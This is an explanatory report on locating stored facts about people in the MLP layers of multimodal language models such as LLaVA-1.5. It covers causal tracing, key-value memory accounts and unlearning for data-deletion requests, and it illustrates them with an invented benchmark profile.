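# Locating stored facts about people in the MLP layers of multimodal language models

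## What does it mean for a model to store facts about a person?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. Given a photograph of a famous politician and asked where the politician lives, it can often name the right city, even though nothing in the photograph shows it. The answer has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model stores this fact only in the sense that its particular weights lead it to output that city when the input contains the politician's face or name. Locating the fact means finding which weights are responsible for that output.

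In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, concluded from three tests that models store facts about people mainly in the early-to-middle MLP layers of the decoder, the part that generates text. They also concluded that editing those layers does comparatively little damage to the model's vision. The location matters because the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to request the deletion of their personal data, and deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it.

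In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) write that retraining a model without the person's data, the obvious remedy, is computationally prohibitive, and that nobody could be sure of having excluded all the sensitive data. Researchers therefore work on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives chosen information but keeps the rest. If they knew which weights hold that information, they would have far fewer weights to change.

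### From photograph to answer

Most of the KAIST experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. It follows the usual design for models that produce text from images, which Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. Engineers connect a vision encoder to a large language model with a small bridge, which they train on pairs of images and texts. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, took the vision encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and used Vicuna, an open chat model, as the language model, or decoder. Their bridge, called the projector, is a two-layer network. The vision encoder has 24 layers and the decoder has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

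Lena Forsberg is a fictional environmental scientist who comes from Stockholm and lives in Oslo. Her profile is a sample from the benchmark that supplies the people in the KAIST experiments. A user gives the model her photograph and types, "Where does this person live?"

The vision encoder takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 pixels a side. For each square it produces a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that describes that patch in the context of the others. The projector then converts each vector to the length that the decoder uses for words. The first LLaVA did this with a single matrix multiplication, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents as a way to connect image features to the decoder's word-embedding space. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network, which works somewhat better. The result is a sequence of 576 vectors,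 called image tokens, that don't correspond to particular words. As *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the model joins them to the vectors for the question's own tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes the whole sequence through the decoder.

From this point on, the decoder handles both kinds of token alike. At the last position of the sequence, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "Oslo" has the highest probability, the model outputs it, appends it to the input and computes the next token.

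A question that names the person, such as "Where does Lena Forsberg live?", involves no photograph, so the model doesn't use the vision encoder or the projector. It splits the name into a handful of tokens, looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors straight to the decoder. The papers call the version with a photograph VQA and the version with a name QA, but "image question" and "name question" are plainer. The content tokens are the ones that carry the clue to who the person is, which are the image tokens in an image question and the name's tokens in a name question. These clues differ greatly in form, since a name is already a symbol, while a face is spread over hundreds of patches, none of which is a face by itself. Yet both questions require the model to produce the same word at the end of the sequence. Only experiments can show whether it uses the same weights to do so.

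### Inside a decoder layer

Each position in the sequence has one vector that travels up through the decoder. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. A decoder layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as follows, with $h$ for the vectors that enter the layer and a rescaling step left aside:

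$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Attempts to locate facts depend on this, because an experimenter can swap one part's contribution for another, leave the other contributions at that depth unchanged, and see what happens to the answer. An early contribution can also matter in late layers because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

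Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention layer assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from them to the stream. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Without attention, the last position in Forsberg's image question would contain nothing from her photograph, since the photograph occupies other positions.

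The MLP does the opposite kind of work. It treats every position separately, with the same weights each time, and transforms what it finds there. In the original transformer it consisted of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Most current models use a gated version with three matrices, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that have it. For an input vector $x$ it computes

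$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(xW_{\mathrm{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}})\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

The layer multiplies $x$ by the up projection and, separately, by the gate projection, which gives two long lists of equal length. It passes the gate list through the SiLU function, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Then it multiplies the two lists entry by entry ($\odot$), and the down projection brings the result back to the width of the stream.

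If the up projection gives 0.5 for an entry and the gate projection gives 4, SiLU turns the 4 into 3.93 and the product is 1.96. If the gate projection gives −4 instead, SiLU turns it into −0.07 and the product is about −0.04, so the entry adds almost nothing to the stream. Each entry has a fixed vector, its row of the down projection, which is multiplied by this product and added to the stream. A matrix of numbers might hold an address this way. An entry could switch on for patterns typical of Forsberg's face, and its row could push the stream towards "Oslo". A real fact may well be spread over many entries and several layers. Ko and colleagues change these three projections when they edit an MLP layer.

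### People who do not exist

Real people make poor test subjects for this kind of work because nobody can say exactly what a model learned about a given politician, or from how many web pages. MLLMU-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built to test unlearning in multimodal models, therefore uses 500 invented people. Their faces come from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and GPT-4o wrote a biography to go with each face. A profile gives the person's name, birthplace, gender, date of birth, employment, height, education, annual salary, residence, medical conditions, parents' occupations and some "fun facts". One of the invented people, Forsberg, earns €62,000, is 168 cm tall, has walked the Camino de Santiago and has a cat named Saffron. There are 14 questions about each person, seven with the picture and seven in text alone. Another 153 profiles describe real celebrities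 and are used only to test whether the unlearning has damaged what the model could already say about other people.

The experiments start from a base model, the released version of LLaVA-1.5, which was not trained on these profiles. Fine-tuning it on all 500 produces a second model that can answer questions about them. The papers call this second model "vanilla", but because it has been modified, this report calls it the "profile-tuned model". Unlearning starts from the profile-tuned model. The benchmark assigns 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the invented people to a forget set, whose facts should be removed, and the rest to a retain set, whose facts should stay. At 5 per cent, that means 25 people to forget and 475 to keep. The benchmark also has a test set with the forgotten people in new poses and the questions reworded, to catch a model that has only stopped responding to a particular photograph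 or phrasing.

Both research groups fine-tuned with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small; Ko and colleagues set it to 8. At that rank, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, while ordinary fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, one can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$ without changing the matrix's shape.

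So each weight in the base model has a counterpart in the profile-tuned model, and the two models differ only in the matrices that had adapters. Whatever fine-tuning taught the model about Forsberg must lie in that difference, even if unchanged weights help turn it into an answer. The choice of which matrices get adapters therefore limits where the facts can be stored. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues attached adapters only to attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen. A model that learned the 500 profiles this way could not store any new address in its MLP weights, even if the MLPs would otherwise be a likely place for it.

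### Scoring an answer

To compare models, or two runs of one model, Ko and colleagues need a number for how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Checking whether it prints the right city would be too coarse, because a small push towards "Oslo" would often leave no trace in the printed text. They use the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$S = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

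Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $a_{<t}$ are the correct tokens before it. For a name question, the prompt contains the name and no image.

Suppose the correct answer is "Oslo, Norway", which has three tokens: the city, the comma and the country. Given Forsberg's photograph, the profile-tuned model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, so $S$ is −1.02. The base model can use only general plausibility, and it assigns "Oslo" a probability of 0.02. It still assigns 0.8 to the comma and 0.9 to "Norway", because any competent language model can continue from "Oslo". Its score is −4.24. The profile-tuned model's score is 3.22 higher, which makes the whole answer 25 times as probable. All of this difference comes from "Oslo", the only token that depends on who the person is.

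$S$ is never above zero, and higher is better. Long answers tend to score lower than short ones, so scores are comparable only for the same answer to the same question. $S$ can also rise a lot while the model's answer stays wrong. If an intervention raised the probability of "Oslo" from 0.0002 to 0.02, $S$ would rise by 4.6, but the model might still answer "Stockholm". A rise in $S$ therefore shows that information favouring the right answer has reached the output, but not that the model can now answer the question.

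### Used, stored, editable

"The fact about Forsberg is in layer 10" could mean any of several things, and people often slide from one to another.

Storing a fact about a person could mean that the model relies on a particular layer, such as layer 10, to produce "Oslo", so that corrupting what the layer computes removes the answer. Causal tracing tests for this by restoring internal activations from a correct run into a corrupted one. But a layer can be necessary without storing any facts. For example, an attention layer might only carry "Oslo" from the image tokens to the end of the sequence.

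Or it could mean that the weights of layer 10 store the fact. The natural test is a weight transplant, which copies selected weights from the profile-tuned model into the base model and measures whether $S$ goes up. If layer 10 only passed on what other layers supplied, transplanting its weights should raise $S$ very little.

Finally, it could mean that editing layer 10 can remove Forsberg's address and leave everything else unchanged. Even if the layer stores the address, this may not be possible, because there might be a second copy in layer 14, or the same weights might help the model recognise her hair colour. An edit can also appear to work on a layer that doesn't store the address, since blocking a layer that merely relays "Oslo" would also stop the model from giving the answer. That would be a poor outcome for a deletion request, because the address would still be in the weights and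 perhaps reachable by another route.

Ko and colleagues study editability using Fisher overlap, which measures how far two kinds of question are sensitive to the same parameters. They compare questions about stored facts, such as where the person lives, with questions that the picture alone can answer, such as the colour of the person's hair. Low overlap suggests that an edit aimed at the facts will do little harm to vision. It does not show whether the edit will remove the fact, so they had to carry out the unlearning to find out. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that even when researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed by intervention that it matters, they may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. One complication they cite is the hydra effect, in which other layers compensate for the one that an experimenter has disabled.

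## Why are early-to-middle MLP layers the leading candidates?

Ko and colleagues had good reason to suspect the MLP layers before they tested LLaVA. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers working on text-only language models gathered evidence that MLP layers in the lower and middle part of a model supply the facts in its answers. Ko and colleagues cite this work and describe their own result as consistent with it. The models in those studies are now old and small, but later work has repeated the main experiments on newer ones, and some of it is specifically about people.

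### Keys and values

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, yet early research on transformers mostly dealt with attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what the MLP layers do. They pointed out that the formula for an MLP layer is almost the same as the formula for a key-value memory, a kind of soft lookup table. If one leaves out the bias terms, it is

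$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, the rows $k_i$ of the first matrix are the keys, and the rows $v_i$ of the second are the values. The function $f$ can be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each key describes a pattern, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the vector matches it. The layer adds each value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the vector matches the corresponding key.

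Take a toy model whose vectors have four numbers. The first is large when the text names Lena Forsberg, and the second when it names another invented person, Marco Silva. The third raises the probability of "Oslo" and the fourth that of "Lima". The MLP layer has two keys and two values:

$$k_1 = (1,-1,0,0), \quad v_1 = (0,0,3,0)$$
$$k_2 = (-1,1,0,0), \quad v_2 = (0,0,0,3)$$

Suppose that after the words "Lena Forsberg" the vector is $x = (3,1,0,0)$. Its match with $k_1$ is 2, and its match with $k_2$ is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The layer therefore outputs $2v_1 = (0,0,6,0)$, and the vector in the stream becomes $(3,1,6,0)$, which favours "Oslo". For Silva, with $x = (1,3,0,0)$, the same weights would add $(0,0,0,6)$ and favour "Lima". In this model, we can locate Forsberg's address exactly. Changing the 3 in $v_1$ to zero would delete it without affecting Silva's. In the gated MLPs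 that Ko and colleagues edit, the gate and up projections together act as the keys, and the rows of the down projection are the values.

Real layers are much messier. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training texts that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in layer 1 matched texts that ended in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched texts about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that actually followed the best-matching text. In the upper layers the two agreed in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, far more often than chance, but in layers 1 to 10 they almost never agreed. Each layer also combined hundreds of values at a time, and in at least 68 per cent of examples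 the layer's top prediction differed from every individual value's.

The keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, while topics and meanings appeared from layer 10 upwards. On its own, this evidence doesn't favour the early layers, and it might be a reason to look for facts about people in the upper half of a model. However, a layer that can match only surface patterns could still pick out a person, because a written name is itself a surface pattern.

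### The early site in GPT models

The evidence for a particular depth came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, usually called ROME after its editing method. They studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on 1,000 sentences that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". For causal tracing, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, then restored activations one place at a time.

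The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Meng and colleagues called this region the early site. As expected, they also found a late site in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

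When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately, MLPs regained up to 6.6 points at the last token of the name, while attention regained only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, a fifth of the model. These figures therefore locate the early site only to within a broad range of layers.

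Their severing test is more informative. Restoring the vector in a low layer could help because the vector already contains information about Seattle, or because it contains only an undamaged name from which later MLP layers produce that information. To find out which, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at that token in their damaged state and restored the vector again. Restoring it in the lowest layers now did almost nothing, while restoring it higher up still worked. So the low layers depend on later MLPs to produce the information about Seattle from the name, and the MLPs have mostly done this by the higher layers. Freezing attention instead caused no such change.

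Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their examples include exceptions, such as Windows Media Player, where the decisive token was "Windows" and not "Player". They found the same early site in other GPT-type models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the layers with the strongest effect differed from model to model. Layer 15 of 48 is about a third of the way up, so a rough guess for LLaVA's 32-layer decoder would be layer 10.

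The pattern has held up in some newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced factual recall in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order rather than left to right. All four had an early site at the last token of the name, mainly in MLPs, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. Qwen may be a partial exception, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places its factual recall more in attention than in MLPs.

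### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to trace facts to individual neurons, each of which is one key with its value, rather than to a run of ten layers. They gave BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, since those were more likely to reflect the fact than the phrasing.

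This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Dai and colleagues also tried erasing whole kinds of personal information. For place of birth, they set 20 neurons to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right words, roughly doubled on places of birth and rose by 1 per cent on other kinds of fact.

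That supports the key-value account but not the case for early layers, because most of these neurons were near the top of BERT. The difference may arise because the researchers measured neurons at the blank, where BERT outputs the answer, while the early site in GPT-2 XL is at the subject's name. They also examined only MLP neurons, so their method could not have shown that attention matters more.

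### Enrichment, relation, extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the order of the steps by which a model recalls a fact. They studied GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

The process starts with enrichment at the last token of the subject's name. To measure it, the researchers translated the vector at that position into its 50 most probable words and calculated what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Attention only draws on earlier positions, so when the question follows the name, the model assembles these associations without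 using the question. Cancelling ten early MLP layers at this position reduced the share of related words by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for cancelling attention there.

Next, the relation ("is owned by") has to reach the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the text, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the name lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking the name lowered it by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the name had its effect in later layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the information from the name does.

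Attention then extracts the one fact that fits the relation. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution at the last position, compared with 31 per cent for MLP layers. Attention does more than copy the answer, which on average ranked about 1,000th among the words in the subject's vector before attention raised it to first.

This last step complicates the search for facts in MLPs alone. In about 30 per cent of GPT-2's extractions and 39 per cent of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. MLPs may add associations to the subject's vector while some of the specific links are stored in attention heads. An unlearning method that changes only MLP layers could leave those links in place.

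### Why depth matters

A model can't retrieve facts about Michael Jordan from the token "Jordan" alone, which could also refer to a country. Attention first has to bring information about "Michael" to that position. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses this example to explain how MLP layers at the "Jordan" token can combine the two words into a feature for the man and then add information the weights associate with him. The last token of a name matters so much because it is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others.

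*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the two parts of this process in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, by restoring components and recording how much of the answer's score came back (the indirect effect). Restoring attention in layer 0 gave an indirect effect of 0.24, restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. The MLPs work best when the first attention layer has already put the name together. They also work as a group, since no single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03.

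There is also an upper limit on which layers can supply the fact. If attention copies from the subject's vector in the middle and upper layers, it can't use anything an MLP adds to that vector afterwards. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) measured how early the vector is ready by copying it from one layer into all later layers, so that the model could not process the name any further. The earliest layer from which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

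So there are reasons to expect facts to be stored in the early-to-middle layers, after the name is complete and before attention uses the facts. But Hochman and colleagues dispute that a fact has a fixed location there, and call the usual view "simplistic and misleading". When they searched for the smallest set of layers that could produce an answer, they usually needed several, and the layers were often not consecutive. In more than 80 per cent of cases they also found a different set that worked, which typically ended much deeper in the model. They don't know whether the model normally uses these alternatives. Since they tested whole layers, their results don't show how much MLPs and attention each contribute.

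### Evidence about people

Most of the facts in these studies concern companies, places and products as well as people. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove everything a model can say about one entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan. They traced 100 entities from RWKU, an unlearning benchmark, and repeated the severing test. Disabling MLPs reduced the effect of restored activations much more than disabling attention did.

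Their account of the depth is inconsistent. In the caption to their plots, they describe an early site in the middle layers at the last token of the name, as in GPT-2 XL, but in the text they write that MLPs have their greatest advantage in higher layers and at the final token. Their study is therefore weak evidence for any particular depth, although it is good evidence for MLPs over attention.

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, studied a case closer to the one in the KAIST study. They entered an unlearning contest whose organisers had fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on documents that included personal details of invented people. They traced 125 questions, such as "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?", in the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions. In both, restoring activations in layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answer, and they concluded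 that MLPs in these layers store the links between people and their details.

The tracing supports only the part of the claim about layers 0 to 5, because it restored the whole vector at each position, to which both attention and MLPs contribute. The evidence for MLPs comes from a comparison of unlearning runs on the 7B model. Training only the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 made the model forget more of the material it should lose, with a knowledge score of 0.29, compared with 0.61 when only attention was trained. But the model also kept less of the material it should retain, scoring 0.84 after MLP training and 0.96 after attention training. MLP layers usually have about twice as many weights as attention layers, so part of the difference may come from changing more of the model.

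Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, also studied single neurons, but where the name appears in the prompt. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently whenever a prompt mentions a particular entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of 200 well-known entities, 48 of which they classed as people. Reversing and amplifying the activation of Barack Obama's cell reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12 per cent of its normal level, but left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The same cell responded to most misspellings of Obama's name.

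Only 26 of the 48 people had a cell that passed this kind of test, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models. Some entity cells are also not specific to one entity. In Yona and colleagues' list, Helen of Troy has the same cell as Troy, and Atlético de Madrid has the same cell as Madrid, which suggests that those cells respond to the last word. Even a cell that is specific to one person might only identify that person, so that suppressing it blocks access to facts stored in other weights.

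### From activations to weights, and from names to faces

The same doubt applies to the early site as a whole, because causal tracing shows which layers the model uses, not where it stores facts. The severing test shows that the model needs MLP computation at the name, but that computation could be either recognizing the subject or recalling the fact. Both Dai et al. and Agrawal and Huang changed weights, but damaging a layer that only identifies a person would also make the answers worse. Determining whether the early site stores the facts therefore requires a weight transplant.

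All these studies also gave the model a written name, and a photograph has no equivalent of a name's last token. In LLaVA, the last of the 576 image tokens can draw on all the others, but it comes from the bottom right-hand corner, which may show only a wall. The vision encoder has already combined information from different patches, so a person's identity might be present in many image tokens as soon as they enter the decoder. If the decoder instead needs several layers to work out the identity from the face, the MLP layers that matter for photographs would probably lie deeper than those that matter for names.

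## How does causal tracing find the layers that use a person's identity?

In causal tracing, an experimenter takes a question that the model answers correctly, corrupts the part of the input that the answer depends on, and then restores pieces of the original computation one at a time. If restoring a piece brings back the correct answer, that piece carried information used to produce it. Meng and colleagues developed the method on text, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues still described its use in multimodal models as relatively limited. Ko and colleagues traced photographs and names separately to compare them.

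### Three runs of one model

In the clean run, the profile-tuned model processes Lena Forsberg's photograph and the question "Where does this person live?" as usual. The experimenter records the model's activations, including what each attention and MLP module adds to the residual stream at every position.

The corrupted run keeps the question but replaces the photograph with one of Marco Silva, who lives in Lima. The experimenter still scores the answer "Oslo, Norway", which is now wrong for the person in the picture, so its score $S$ drops.

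The restored run repeats the corrupted run with one substitution. When the computation reaches a chosen part, such as the MLP of layer 10 at the image tokens, the experimenter throws away its output and inserts the output recorded in the clean run. The later layers then work normally on this mixture of Silva's photograph and one piece of Forsberg's. The indirect effect is the score that this piece regains:

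$$\mathrm{IE}_{m,\ell,g} = S^{\text{restored}}_{m,\ell,g} - S^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ is the kind of component, $\ell$ is the layer and $g$ is the group of tokens. The numbers below are invented. As before, the comma and "Norway" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 in every run, so only the probability of "Oslo" changes.

| Run | Probability of "Oslo" | $S$ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
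| Clean, Forsberg's photograph | 0.5 | −1.02 | |
| Corrupted, Silva's photograph | 0.002 | −6.54 | |
| Restored MLP output, layer 10, image tokens | 0.02 | −4.24 | 2.30 |
| Restored MLP output, layer 25, image tokens | 0.002 | −6.54 | 0.00 |
| Restored attention output, layer 20, last token | 0.01 | −4.93 | 1.61 |

The swap lowers the score by 5.52 points, which Meng and colleagues call the total effect. Restoring layer 10's MLP recovers 2.30 of those points and makes "Oslo" ten times as probable, although the model would probably still answer "Lima". Restoring layer 25's MLP recovers none, perhaps because later layers no longer read from the image tokens. The indirect effects of different components don't have to add up to the total effect, since two components may carry the same information.

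### What Ko and colleagues restored

Causal tracing is applied to three components: the hidden state, the MLP output and the attention output. The hidden state is the whole vector in the residual stream after a given layer. Restoring it at the image tokens in the lowest layer is nearly the same as putting Forsberg's photograph back. The MLP and attention outputs are only what each module adds in that layer, so tracing them separately can show which of the two matters at a given depth, while tracing the hidden state can't.

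They also divided the prompt into five groups of tokens: the content tokens, the phrase that refers to the person, the rest of the question, the markers of the chat format, and the final token before the answer. They restored all the positions in a group at once. With three components, 32 layers and five groups, a full map for one question takes 480 restored runs.

Photographs suit this procedure because LLaVA-1.5 turns each one into 576 image tokens, so each vector from Forsberg's photograph can replace the vector from the same square of Silva's. Names are harder to match token for token, since one may split into three tokens and another into five. For name questions, Ko and colleagues put the other person's name in the same position in the prompt.

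### Where the effects peaked in LLaVA

The MLP effect was strongest at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for image questions, and at the name in layers 0 to 5 for name questions. For both types of question, the attention effect was strongest at the last token in the middle-to-late layers. The hidden-state maps combined the MLP and attention patterns.

Ko and colleagues conclude that MLPs at the content tokens retrieve the person's information and that attention then moves it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed the same sequence for GPT-2 XL. Scaling their GPT-2 XL result to 32 layers gives a rough guess of layer 10, which is within the image band. The name band is below layer 10 and matches the layers that Agrawal and Huang found for invented people in OLMo.

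Ko and colleagues suggest that the gap between the bands arises because a name acts early through its surface form, while the model has to integrate a face across many image tokens before the face can affect the answer. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers match shallow patterns. But the trace only shows when each cue has its effect, and other explanations would produce the same timing. For example, the decoder was trained on text before it was connected to a vision encoder, so it might need several layers to convert any image token, not just those from a face, into a form that its MLPs can use. Tracing questions about landmarks or car logos would help to separate these explanations. The two bands also raise the question of whether the model stores one set of facts or two.

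The image band is less sharply bounded than "layers 7 to 12" suggests. To choose layers for unlearning, Ko and colleagues ranked the MLP layers by their indirect effect at the image tokens, leaving out layers 0 and 1, and kept the top eight: 7, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15 and 18. The list omits layers 11 and 12 and includes four layers above the band.

The layer 0 results in the name trace need particular caution. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL and disregarded them, because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly influences the output whatever the task. LLaVA's decoder is a different model, but it could have a similar problem. The layer 0 MLP receives little information beyond the tokens of the name, so restoring its output may do little more than supply the name again. This explanation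 is harder to defend for layers 3 to 5.

### Swapping the person or adding noise

Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. Adding noise requires no second prompt, but the model was never trained on such inputs.

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The MLP effect at the last token of the name peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped names. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

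Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing the fact. They give some evidence from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads normally find "Mary" with the help of earlier heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by swapping names, restoring the earlier heads' signals brought back the full preference for "Mary". When they used noise instead, restoring those signals brought back only about half. They don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

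Noise can also fail to remove the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right completion. Adding noise to images can fail in a similar way. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, asked three vision-language models whether a request was safe given a picture. Adding noise to the image tokens of an unsafe picture changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of 66 cases.

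Using a swap instead of noise therefore makes the KAIST result more convincing. It also weakens one of the reasons for expecting that result, because the early site in GPT-2 XL was found using noise.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out, however, that swapping one person for another reveals only the components that respond differently to the two people. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country they lead, for example, doesn't reveal the components that make the answer a country, because those work the same way for both. For Forsberg and Silva, this is mostly an advantage, since both runs call for a city and the trace can isolate the effect of who the person is. But the result depends on the replacement. If the second photograph showed another resident of Oslo, the score might hardly fall, leaving almost nothing to restore.

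Forsberg's and Silva's photographs also differ in hair, clothing, lighting and background, so swapping them changes much more than the face. If fine-tuning had taught the model to recognise Forsberg's picture by her jacket, restoring the jacket's tokens would bring "Oslo" back just as well. The trace therefore shows that the photograph has its effect through the MLPs in layers 7 to 12, but not how much of that effect is due to the face. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) recommends pairs of images that differ in a single concept, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues edited their pictures so that a typical pair differed in less than 3 per cent of the image.

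### Hundreds of tokens at once

Restoring the MLP output at all the image tokens replaces 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 2.4 million numbers. Restoring it at the last token replaces only 4,096. A stronger effect at the image tokens therefore doesn't show that a typical image token matters more than the last token. Comparing layers for the same group of tokens is fairer, because each restoration replaces the same number of values.

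Tracing by token group also hides which parts of the picture matter. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and other models blurred, noisy or dark photographs, then restored image tokens from the clear versions. They first ranked the tokens by their estimated influence on the answer. When they restored tokens after LLaVA's projector, the top 11 of the 576 recovered half as many answers as the whole set. Restoring tokens in random order took about 127 to do the same. These were general multiple-choice questions, so the figure for faces may differ. If it is similar, the effect in layers 7 to 12 could come from a dozen tokens, and a map by token group couldn't show whether they lie on the eyes, the hair or the background.

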